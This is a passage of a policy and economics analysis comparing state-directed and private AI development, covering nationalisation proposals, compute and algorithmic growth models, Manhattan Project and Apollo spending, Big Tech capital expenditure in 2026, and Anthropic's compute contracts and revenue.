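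Others doubted the fusion example. One reader thought that researchers in the 1960s had lacked the magnets, materials and electronics they needed, so centralisation was more likely a result of the difficulty than its cause. Another pointed out that many of today's private fusion companies have gone back to non-tokamak designs from the 1960s, and that each relies on different technical advances. If a single missing technology had held the field back, they would all be using it. The exchange did not settle what had slowed fusion, but it describes a danger for any national AI project, that the winners of an early argument about methods may control the money for decades.

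Another reader argued that a single project would probably be less well run than the best of several competitors. Research speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how teams share what they learn, so a badly run organisation with ten times the budget may still achieve less than a well-run one. One of the note's authors tentatively agreed that centralising would be more likely to slow AI down, but might have changed their mind if the pooled project had far more compute. A further reader disagreed about money, arguing that a single project with no close competitor could charge monopoly prices and pay researchers less, so it might be able to afford more research.

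A government could fund AI development without requiring a merger, and one participant suggested that the fastest arrangement would be light government involvement that put more money into the existing race. A state could also fund approaches that private firms neglect. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) proposed a broad, Apollo-style civilian programme to fund alternatives to the methods that attract most private investment. Martell had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, and Chessen worked on AGI and geopolitics at RAND. They warned that a secret race to build the most infrastructure would favour China, which was adding about five times as much power generation each year as the United States.

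Hadshar and Davidson also doubted that a merger was inevitable. Rising costs push firms out of the market, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and still make a profit. The government can meet its security needs through defence contracts and partnerships with several companies. Aschenbrenner's forecast also allows for contracts and joint ventures, so the disagreement is over whether the laboratories would have to combine their research. Overall, Hadshar and Davidson leaned against a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power.

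### Nationalisation for the sake of control

In 2026 many of those who called for public ownership of AI companies were not trying to speed up AI development. Adam Thierer, an opponent of state control, listed the usual reasons for it in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as safety, security, job protection and the sharing of wealth, but not speed.

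In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wrote that he wanted the government to take the companies without paying for them, and that the Defense Production Act could give it the means. He called this a question of sovereignty. Seizure without payment would probably frighten off investors and some of the staff, which would slow development, at least for a time.

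In May 2026, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett proposed a milder step, nationalising parts of the industry. Khanna (2026) replied in *Who should own AI?* that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player.

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted AI companies to pay a one-time 50% tax on their stock, in shares, to a public fund (Fortune, 2026). A few months earlier, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a bill to halt data-centre construction nationwide, which showed his views on pace more clearly. He said the bill was meant to stop the global race, according to *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab*, a hostile opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari went further and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent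 Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Townhall's opinion piece *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) urged the White House to get developers to spend at least 75% of their compute on serving businesses, researchers and the public, and to aim the Genesis Mission at curing cancer. It opposed a complete halt but called for less compute to go into AI systems that build their own successors. By the start of December, even the leading laboratories were asking for legal limits on their pace, but Congress had passed no new law, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan.

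A government that took over the laboratories for these reasons might well develop AI more slowly than the companies had. The case for a faster state depends on leaders who want speed and will pool the industry to get it, a combination that was hard to find in late 2026. Trump rejected calls to slow down and told *TIME* that the government "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model was the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which came without a board seat. A similar stake in a laboratory wouldn't let the government choose its goals or make it share its chips with a rival.

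## The case that ownership makes little difference

Some people think that even full public ownership of AI development, let alone a minority stake like the US government's in Intel, would only slightly change when transformative AI arrives.

One reader objected when Lovely described the conflict over AI as "capitalism versus humanity". The reader granted that capitalism is probably faster, but didn't think that focusing on the economic system helped to analyse extinction risk, or that changing the system was a useful way to reduce it. The Soviet Union had built nuclear and biological weapons, apparently no more safely than capitalist countries did. China's AI industry largely follows state priorities such as security and economic growth, and the reader expected the government to pursue these with or without markets. Chalmers's remark to Lovely about socialist societies supports the same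 view.

These examples suggest that governments of all kinds want powerful technology, but they don't show how quickly governments would get it. The argument for a small gap also has to explain why governments would move about as fast as firms. The most plausible explanation is that both use the same improving chips and published research and face the same rivalry between countries.

### How shared progress limits the gap

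*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, estimates that better chips, higher spending and better algorithms together increase effective compute about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is only a year behind, and one with a hundredth is two years behind, as long as they all keep growing at the same pace.

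However, a state might not keep up with the growth in spending. The paper estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 2.5 for algorithms. If each dollar has bought 30% more compute every year, as Berg and Ho assumed, spending must have roughly tripled each year.

Suppose private firms and a state start with the same amount of effective compute, and transformative AI needs 10,000 times more. The firms would reach that level in four years. How long the state would take depends on how fast its budget grows and whether algorithms keep improving regardless of what it spends.

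| State's yearly spending | Algorithms improve at the same rate regardless | Algorithms slow down in proportion to compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Triples, like the firms' spending | 4 years | 4 years |
| Doubles | 4.9 years | 5.8 years |
| Stays flat | 7.8 years | 21 years |

Even with a flat budget, the state needs just twice as long if it gets better algorithms for free, but about five times as long if better algorithms depend on its own spending. The argument that ownership makes little difference therefore relies heavily on shared research.

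### Whether research is shared

Better algorithms help latecomers a great deal. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could therefore match the leader's present model without buying more chips, in about two years at the low end of that range or seven months at the high end.

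That works only if the latecomer can learn the better methods. Companies publish some of them and keep others secret, so a government without access to company staff would have to rediscover part of what the leaders know. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that this might not take much hardware. It catalogued past improvements and counted how many could still have been found under various limits on compute. It concluded that compute limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip export controls would probably not slow it much in rival states. Only limits 10 to 100 times below the compute that frontier models used in 2025 seemed likely to have a real effect.

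A count of this kind gives a minor improvement the same weight as a major one. It also fits poorly with the earlier finding, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, that most efficiency gains appeared only as compute increased. Researchers might discover a method in a small experiment but see little benefit from it until someone pays for a large one.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made the opposite assumption, that algorithmic progress depends on compute spent on experiments. They wanted to forecast the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In their model, algorithms improve according to

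dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency, E is experimental compute, λ sets how much extra compute helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After a while, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute growth halves, algorithmic progress halves too, and so does growth in the time horizon.

They applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those forecasts, models would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. METR has since recorded faster progress than the trend they extended, so both dates are probably too late. A slowdown in spending would still delay the milestone.

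Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models that each use the same algorithms at different sizes. Time horizon rose with training compute in a similar way in both families, and one common slope explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between models and tests. This supports the link between compute and capability, but it doesn't test the link between experiments and better algorithms, because the algorithms didn't change within each family. Whitfill and colleagues called the assumption about experiments contestable and noted that adding human researchers to the model could weaken it.

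Even if they are right, a state would lose little time as long as private firms elsewhere kept paying for experiments and publishing or leaking the results. The large delays in the table's right-hand column apply when nobody else is doing the work.

### Whether chips improve without commercial customers

Chips seem easier to share than research, because a government can buy the same hardware as a company. Nobody can train a model before enough chips exist, which limits how far ahead any developer can get. Access to chips is not certain, however. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial policy in the global semiconductor sector*, found that chip-making knowledge spreads across borders through factories, their clients and their suppliers, but warned that firms can also withhold advanced technology from particular countries.

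A deeper difficulty is that commercial customers may be the reason chips improve so fast. Governments and commercial customers both played a large part in the early history of the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip. History of Computer Communications, an online history, reports that the US government bought every integrated circuit shipped in 1962, worth $4 million. The Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman missile drove the market until 1964. By 1968 the government was buying $115 million worth, but other customers' purchases had grown from $6 million in 1964 to $197 million, so the government's share was only 37%.

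Falling prices brought in the new customers. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that many components had cost more than $100 when the government was the only buyer, and that by late 1965 some circuits for industrial use cost about a dollar. Robert Noyce, an executive at the chipmaker Fairchild, credited the military with starting this process. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, he estimated that $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of research spending, much of it by companies. Fairchild sold chips to the military, so Noyce had reason to praise the arrangement, but the purchase figures also suggest that public demand started the industry.

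Commercial demand made the chip industry much larger than military orders alone would have. Manufacturers learn to make chips more cheaply as they produce more, and sales pay for the next factory. Today's AI chips descend from Nvidia's graphics processors, which were made for video games. A state that planned the whole economy might have ordered computers for its missiles but had little interest in better video game graphics.

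The effect of slower chip progress compounds over decades. If computing power per dollar grows 30% a year, it rises about 190-fold in 20 years. At 15% a year, the same gain takes more than 37 years. A state could make up some of the difference by spending more, but it would have to keep doing so for a very long time.

The gap therefore depends on how much of the economy the state runs. If it takes over only the AI laboratories, it can still buy chips from an industry that sells to everyone else. Even then, chip companies would lose some of the demand that AI firms now provide, and a public project would have to replace it to keep chips improving at the same rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that growth in training compute would slow substantially if companies stopped seeing a return on their investment and cut spending.

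### Whether rivalry between states is enough

Competition between countries could give a government the urgency that competition for profit gives a firm. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that leaders adopt new technology faster when they fear attack or coercion by other countries. If so, a state that saw a rival pulling ahead in AI would speed up, and the gap between state-directed and private development would close.

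Their evidence concerns adoption, and most countries adopt technology that someone else invented. Rivalry is therefore more likely to make slow countries catch up than to make any government begin early. To respond to a rival, a government also needs to recognise the threat. Today it can judge how close transformative AI is by watching companies sell better models every few months. If governments ran all the leading projects in secret, each would know less about the others and might panic or wait too long.

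### The view that technology arrives on its own schedule

Some people think that neither ownership nor policy much affects which technologies appear or when. In *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, argue that inventions arrive soon after their prerequisites do. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Mechanize founders infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

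Kelly (2010), in a chapter on simultaneous invention, cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who studied 1,546 inventions and found a pattern that fits the idea that inventors are interchangeable. This is good evidence that AI would not depend on any one laboratory, but much weaker evidence about ownership. Hall, Héroult, Bell and Gray all lived in market economies where a patent could make an inventor rich, so their examples can't show what happens without that incentive.

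The essay also notes that the Aztecs and the Spanish, separated for more than 10,000 years, both developed irrigation, cities, currency and professional armies. Over a period that long, a difference of 20 years wouldn't be visible, but it could decide whether alignment researchers finish their work. The GPT-4 example has a similar limit. If the compute appeared in 2020, even the quickest developer could have saved only about two years, but a slow one could have waited much longer.

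Critics objected that people can influence the order and timing of inventions. Kulveit argued in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together. Drago argued in *Technocalvinism* that developers can choose to develop some technologies before others. Barnett and his co-founders themselves allowed that regulation could delay a technology, and the question about private and state development is only about timing.

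### Using an industry without owning it

Private firms can also develop AI quickly while serving the state's purposes. In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, Tabarrok (2024) accepted Aschenbrenner's premises that AGI is achievable and essential to military competition, but denied that the government would therefore take over the laboratories. Armies depend on electricity and steel, yet governments are only customers for these goods, and often not the largest ones. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of their production.

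Governments can usually protect a military advantage by keeping the last few steps secret. A country can buy jet engines and generate electricity, but it can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers who understand them. Tabarrok also listed the internet as an example, but it fits less well because the US Defense Department paid for its early development and universities did most of the work. Integrated circuits are a better example, because Fairchild and Texas Instruments made the chips and the government got its missile computers by paying for research and buying the results.

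AI would fit this pattern if models work like electricity, an input with little military use until someone adds equipment, data and expertise. Tabarrok agreed that if a single model could carry out any task on command, governments would fight to keep it from everyone else. Aaron Scher, replying to the post, doubted that AI that works like electricity would be much safer. AI that spread through a rival's whole economy would still threaten American dominance, even if the rival had to work hard to use it, so Scher wanted restrictions on both the models and their uses.

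Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, give governments another reason to leave the industry in private hands. They argue that general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer have changed warfare more deeply than particular weapons have. If so, a country with thousands of firms using AI might gain more military power than one with a single secret laboratory.

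The United States has only partly arranged this combination for AI. Hamiltonian Journal, a publication of the Alexander Hamilton Society, notes that the Genesis Mission has no way to bring in the companies that build the largest models. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes calls to close this gap with multiyear contracts for leading AI companies and public support for infrastructure. Such contracts would let a government gain much of the private sector's speed, but they offer little evidence of how fast it would be without such companies to hire.

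### Why a small gap could still matter

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each laboratory spends half its compute on making AI more capable, and the period lasts 18 months. Cutting that share to a quarter lengthens the period only to 22.1 months. The delay is small because compute doubles every six months in the model, so a slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages, and because quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress. Even a small delay could still make a large difference to risk.

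That result supports the small-gap view, since halving the effort adds only about four months. But in the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, and near that speed each extra month lowers it by about two percentage points, because safety researchers use the time to learn. If a common rule set the pace for all three laboratories, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the numbers illustrate how delay could matter but are not estimates of the real danger.

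The model compares levels of competition, not kinds of owner, but it suggests that ownership could matter. If a government owned all three laboratories, they would no longer compete, and the government could choose something close to the 69-month pace. Ownership would make little difference only if competition with another country pushed the government to hurry as much as competition among the laboratories would.

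Delay can also be worthless or harmful. If safety researchers learned nothing during the extra months, slower development would expose people to dangerous systems for longer. Evidence that alignment work progresses only when researchers can study the most capable models would therefore support the view that the gap doesn't matter, since earlier years would add little. Evidence that past delays, even short ones, led to useful safety results would count against that view.

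If public teams with few commercial customers repeatedly matched private models within a few months, using methods they had found themselves, that would suggest that ownership has little effect on the speed of AI development. So would steady algorithmic progress during a fall in private spending. But if public teams caught up only after companies had published the method, the gap between public and private models might be small today and large in a world without those companies.

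Ownership could also affect risk in ways unrelated to the arrival date. Lovely replied to the sceptical reader that governments are more likely to pay to reduce extinction risk, while firms tend to pass that cost on to everyone else. The blog post *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier on Security, 2026) recommends treating AI's social and technological problems separately. It calls for higher taxes on profits, stronger antitrust enforcement and wider legal duties for companies, and argues that these reforms address problems of capitalism that AI makes worse but did not create.

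## How much firms and governments spend on AI

By 2026, four American companies were probably spending a larger share of US GDP on AI than either the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon programme took at its peak. People who think a state could beat companies to transformative AI often cite those two programmes as proof of how much a government will spend on an urgent goal.

### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost

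The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of GDP in their peak year, according to Stine's 2009 report for the US Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion in total over five fiscal years, and Apollo about $98 billion over 14.

A programme's peak share of GDP measures how much of the economy a government diverted at one time, so it is a better guide to urgency than total cost, which covers the whole programme and grows with every year it lasts. Federal energy research cost $118 billion over 35 years, more than Apollo, but took only about 0.1% of GDP in its peak year.

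Totals adjusted for inflation also make old programmes look small relative to the economy of their time, because the economy has grown much faster than prices. Apollo cost $19.4 billion in the dollars of the time. Stine's figures imply that this was about 2.6% of one year's GDP in the mid-1960s, and the same share of today's GDP would be more than $800 billion.

Berg and Ho used a higher share of GDP to calculate what a national AI project could achieve. Their figure of $244 billion a year is 0.8% of GDP, which they give as the peak for all of NASA, including its work outside Apollo. Stine's figures suggest a slightly lower peak for NASA, about 0.6%, since Apollo received $3.0 billion of the agency's $4.5 billion in 1966.

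### What four companies are spending in 2026

Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft own most of the largest data centres. In January 2026 they planned a little over $640 billion of capital expenditure for the year, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of their accounts (Fitzgerald 2026). By late October the plans had grown to $720–740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so meeting these plans would take roughly another $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter.

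Berg and Ho's figures imply a GDP of about $30.5 trillion in 2025. With 5% growth before adjusting for inflation, GDP would be about $32 trillion in 2026, and the midpoint of the four companies' plans would be 2.3% of it. That is almost six times the share of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak.

This comparison overstates the companies' spending, because some of the money goes abroad and some has nothing to do with AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses, and its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex in the third quarter, or about 65%. The companies rarely separate AI from ordinary cloud computing in their accounts, so any deduction for ordinary cloud computing is a guess.

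It is also hard to tell where the money is spent. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in their worldwide dataset. That figure covers many other owners, but it gives a rough idea of how much of their spending these four do at home.

| Step | Amount left | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capex of the four companies in 2026 | $730 billion | 2.3% |
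| Remove the 35% of Amazon's capex outside AWS | $653 billion | 2.0% |
| Remove a fifth of the rest for ordinary computing (a guess) | $522 billion | 1.6% |
| Keep the 75% assumed to be in the United States | $392 billion | 1.2% |

The corrected share is still three times the peak of either historical programme and one and a half times NASA's 0.8%. If ordinary computing accounted for half of the spending instead of a fifth, the share would fall to just under 0.8%.

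Moody's, a credit-rating agency, expected the four companies, Oracle and the cloud provider CoreWeave to spend a total of more than $800 billion in 2026 and perhaps more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which builds data centres as well as rockets, planned to spend another $88 billion in 2026.

### An Apollo-scale budget against private money

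At 0.8% of GDP, Berg and Ho's state project would have about $256 billion to spend in 2026. Whether that is a lot depends on which private spending it is compared with, because companies use many of their chips to serve customers, while a national project could use almost all of its chips to build better models. Epoch AI estimated that about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research, but the share is probably lower at companies that rent chips to thousands of other businesses.

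The table converts each gap in spending into time, using the roughly fivefold yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs.

| Private spending | Amount | State budget of $256 billion would put it |
|---|---|---|
| All planned capex of the four companies | $730 billion | 8 months behind |
| Estimated AI spending in the United States | $392 billion | 3 months behind |
| Research part of that, at 60% | $235 billion | Less than a month ahead |
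| Research part of that, at 30% | $118 billion | 6 months ahead |

If the state spent 0.4% of GDP, Apollo's peak share, every result would shift about five months against the state. If the government's money were added to private spending and bought only extra chips, it would raise American AI spending by about 65% and bring transformative AI roughly four months sooner.

The state therefore has little financial advantage over private firms, at least if it spends on the scale of past programmes. Its larger advantage is that it can pool the chips that rival companies have already bought.

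An emergency could push public spending far beyond the Apollo precedent. Aschenbrenner cited a figure of 10% of GDP from the Covid-19 response, which would be about $3.2 trillion today, more than four times the companies' planned capex. But suppliers could not quickly turn that money into data centres. Moody's found that buyers had already reserved almost all the 2027 and 2028 supply of memory for AI systems, and that a grid connection in northern Virginia could take years. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Much of a sudden public budget would go towards outbidding companies for the same equipment.

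### Who owns the computers

Governments used to own the largest AI supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues traced the change in ownership by collecting public information on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They included systems that used chips suited to training AI models and had at least 1% of the computing power of the leading system at the time. They searched company announcements, an existing ranking of supercomputers and records of notable AI models, then checked each entry by hand.

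A system counted as private if a company owned it and as public if a government or university did. Systems with both kinds of owner counted as mixed, as did private projects that received more than a quarter of their funding from a government. The private share of total computing power rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%.

The computing power of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold each year, while that of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold. Over six years, those rates increased the computing power of company systems roughly eightfold relative to public ones. In 2019 the most powerful system in the dataset was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Musk's AI company xAI, with about $7 billion of hardware. The two most expensive government systems,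 Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so adding one large system could noticeably change the shares. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, while governments tend to publish more about their machines than companies do. Pilz and colleagues therefore thought they might have understated the shift to private ownership. They also expect about one in ten of their cost figures to be wrong by more than a factor of three.

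Governments and universities can rent time on private systems, so a machine's owner is not always its user. Companies also need many more computers than a research agency because they serve millions of users, so some of their extra capacity does not speed up research. Even so, a government that wanted to train a frontier model in 2025 would have had to rent or requisition private machines, or spend about ten times as much as it had spent on any earlier system.

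### Current public programmes

No public AI programme in the United States or Europe comes close to these sums. The US Genesis Mission has commitments of just over $5 billion, which would be less than 0.02% of GDP even if the government spent it all in one year. The four companies spend that much on capex in about two and a half days.

The four companies' capex exceeds the entire federal research budget. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US government agency, put federal funding for research and research facilities at $188.6 billion in fiscal 2025, covering everything from weapons to medicine. The four companies spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Capex mostly buys buildings and equipment, so the two figures measure different activities, but they show roughly how much Washington would have to spend to match the companies. The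 administration instead proposed cutting total research funding by 18.5% in fiscal 2026, and the category for general science and basic research by about 31%.

European governments have announced larger sums, but much of the money was meant to come from investors. In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, which aimed to mobilise €200 billion, including a €20 billion fund for a few very large AI data centres. Alphabet's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was more than twice that fund. Pilz and colleagues also noted state-backed projects in France, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and judged most of them small compared with the leading American systems.

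Some public money reaches frontier AI as investment in the companies that develop it. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, have helped fund these companies alongside venture capital firms and big technology companies, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Like the US government's stake in Intel, such investments give a state little say in what a company builds.

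### How companies pay for the build-out

Until recently the largest companies could pay for their data centres out of profits from advertising, software and online shopping and still have cash left over, but now almost none is left. In the first nine months of 2026 the four companies spent $496.7 billion on capital expenditure and took in $498 billion in cash from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish financial news report. In the same months of 2025 they spent $257.4 billion and took in $401.7 billion. Alphabet and Meta also stopped buying back their own shares, which had cost them more than $66 billion in those months of 2025.

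In the third quarter, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each spent more on capital expenditure than their operations generated in cash. The combined shortfall was about $45 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarised a Financial Times report. Only Microsoft could still cover its capital expenditure from its operations.

Borrowing fills part of the gap. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Companies can also keep projects partly off their books. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion. Other investors are to provide about $33 billion, and Meta will rent the buildings once they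 open.

Companies also raise money for AI by selling shares. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion this way and Meta was considering $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Shareholders were already uneasy about the cost of AI. After the third-quarter results, the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value, and Alphabet fell 13% in a day. Slower growth in Google's search revenue also contributed to the fall.

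The five companies that issued those bonds had promised to spend far more through long-term contracts, about $1.3 trillion on leases and $1.9 trillion on other purchases, according to DonanımHaber's *Teknoloji devleri yapay zeka için 3 trilyon dolar daha harcayacak*. Some of these payments are spread over decades, and some are for things other than data centres, such as content licences.

### Anthropic's compute contracts

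AI laboratories rely on such contracts even more than the large technology companies do, because they have no older business to pay for their chips. In September 2026, Reuters reporters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus that Anthropic was preparing for its first public sale of shares. The company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade on infrastructure from six partners, and about 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* carried the Reuters report, which gave these amounts:

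| Supplier | Commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Equipment leases, largely non-cancellable |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | Payable regardless of use, to 2033 |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Payable regardless of use, to 2036 |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Non-cancellable unless Microsoft breaks the contract, to 2033 |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice, to 2029 |
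| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not reported |

The first four commitments total about $414 billion, or about 80% of the $518 billion. The contracts run for up to ten years, although the Korea Times, using the same Reuters reporting, described the $518 billion as spending for the coming year.

Later totals for Anthropic's computing commitments vary because they count different things. Its public prospectus put them at between $542 billion and $567 billion, including capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. The Wall Street Journal, working from another draft, reported more than $600 billion in total commitments, of which Anthropic could not cancel roughly $450 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. The non-cancellable part best shows how firmly the company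 is committed, and estimates of it are fairly close.

Anthropic is counting on rapid growth. Its operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, more than the $9.7 billion Epoch AI had estimated from press reports, and revenue from customers covered a little over a third of them. The $518 billion averages about $52 billion a year, slightly more than the company's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic must keep paying its suppliers even though many of its largest customers can leave.

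Contracts like these help explain how private money can move so early, because a supplier with a guaranteed buyer can borrow and build before the finished models have customers. They also make private spending harder to cut than a government programme that needs new money from Congress every year. Stine found that funding for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and federal energy research rose rapidly and then fell rapidly. But the contracts are reliable only if the buyer can pay. If Anthropic ran out of money, its suppliers could be left with data centres it couldn't pay for, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose money both as suppliers and as investors in the company.

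## How revenue and deployment speed up commercial AI

Anthropic can pay for the computing capacity it has ordered only if its sales keep growing. Sales and use also speed up development less directly. Investors put in more money when they expect more customers, users show the developer where its models fail, and heavy demand gives it a reason to make each answer cheaper. The developer can also use its own models for research, which doesn't require customers. Each of these is a feedback loop, because it helps the company build a better model, which in turn strengthens the loop. A state project could copy some of these loops more easily than others.

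### Sales that pay for compute

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These figures come from the company's filing with the US financial regulator. Most figures for OpenAI, which has not yet sold shares to the public, come from anonymous sources or press accounts of what it told investors.

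| Company and period | Revenue | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | Anthropic, in its filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter | $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace | Anthropic, in its filing (unaudited) |
| OpenAI, third quarter | $10 billion, or $40 billion a year at that pace | An unnamed person familiar with the matter |
| OpenAI, run rate in September | About $50 billion | OpenAI, to investors, according to press reports |
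| OpenAI, recurring revenue in September | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI, run rate at the end of November | About $50 billion | A press report |

The Anthropic figures are from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that Bloomberg's source for OpenAI's third quarter spoke after an investor call. The $70 billion run rate is from Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, and looks too high, because a company with $10 billion in quarterly sales could plausibly end the quarter at a $50 billion run rate but hardly at $70 billion. OpenAI's run rate then stayed flat for two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

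The two companies also count revenue differently, so Anthropic's lead is smaller than it looks. Anthropic includes everything that cloud partners sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

Sales speed up development only if customers pay more than it costs to serve them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the chips that served paying customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). After partner fees and marketing, it kept 66 cents. Its revenue of $16.3 billion was almost twice its total compute bill, including research. OpenAI is in a much weaker position. Its operating loss in the third quarter was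 $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned.

This loop is also slow. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the revenue it earned in 2026 will mostly pay for chips that arrive in 2027 or later. When demand exceeded its supply in the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under its long-term contracts. That purchase was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

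A government can buy chips with taxes instead of sales revenue, and it could spend more in the first year than any young company earns. But its budget wouldn't grow automatically as its models improved. It could charge for use, or count the money AI saved in public services, but legislators would still decide each year whether to spend that money on more compute.

### Expected sales that bring in outside capital

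Investors pay for compute long before customers do. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and investments it could easily sell at the end of June. Its interest alone came to more than $1 billion in half a year.

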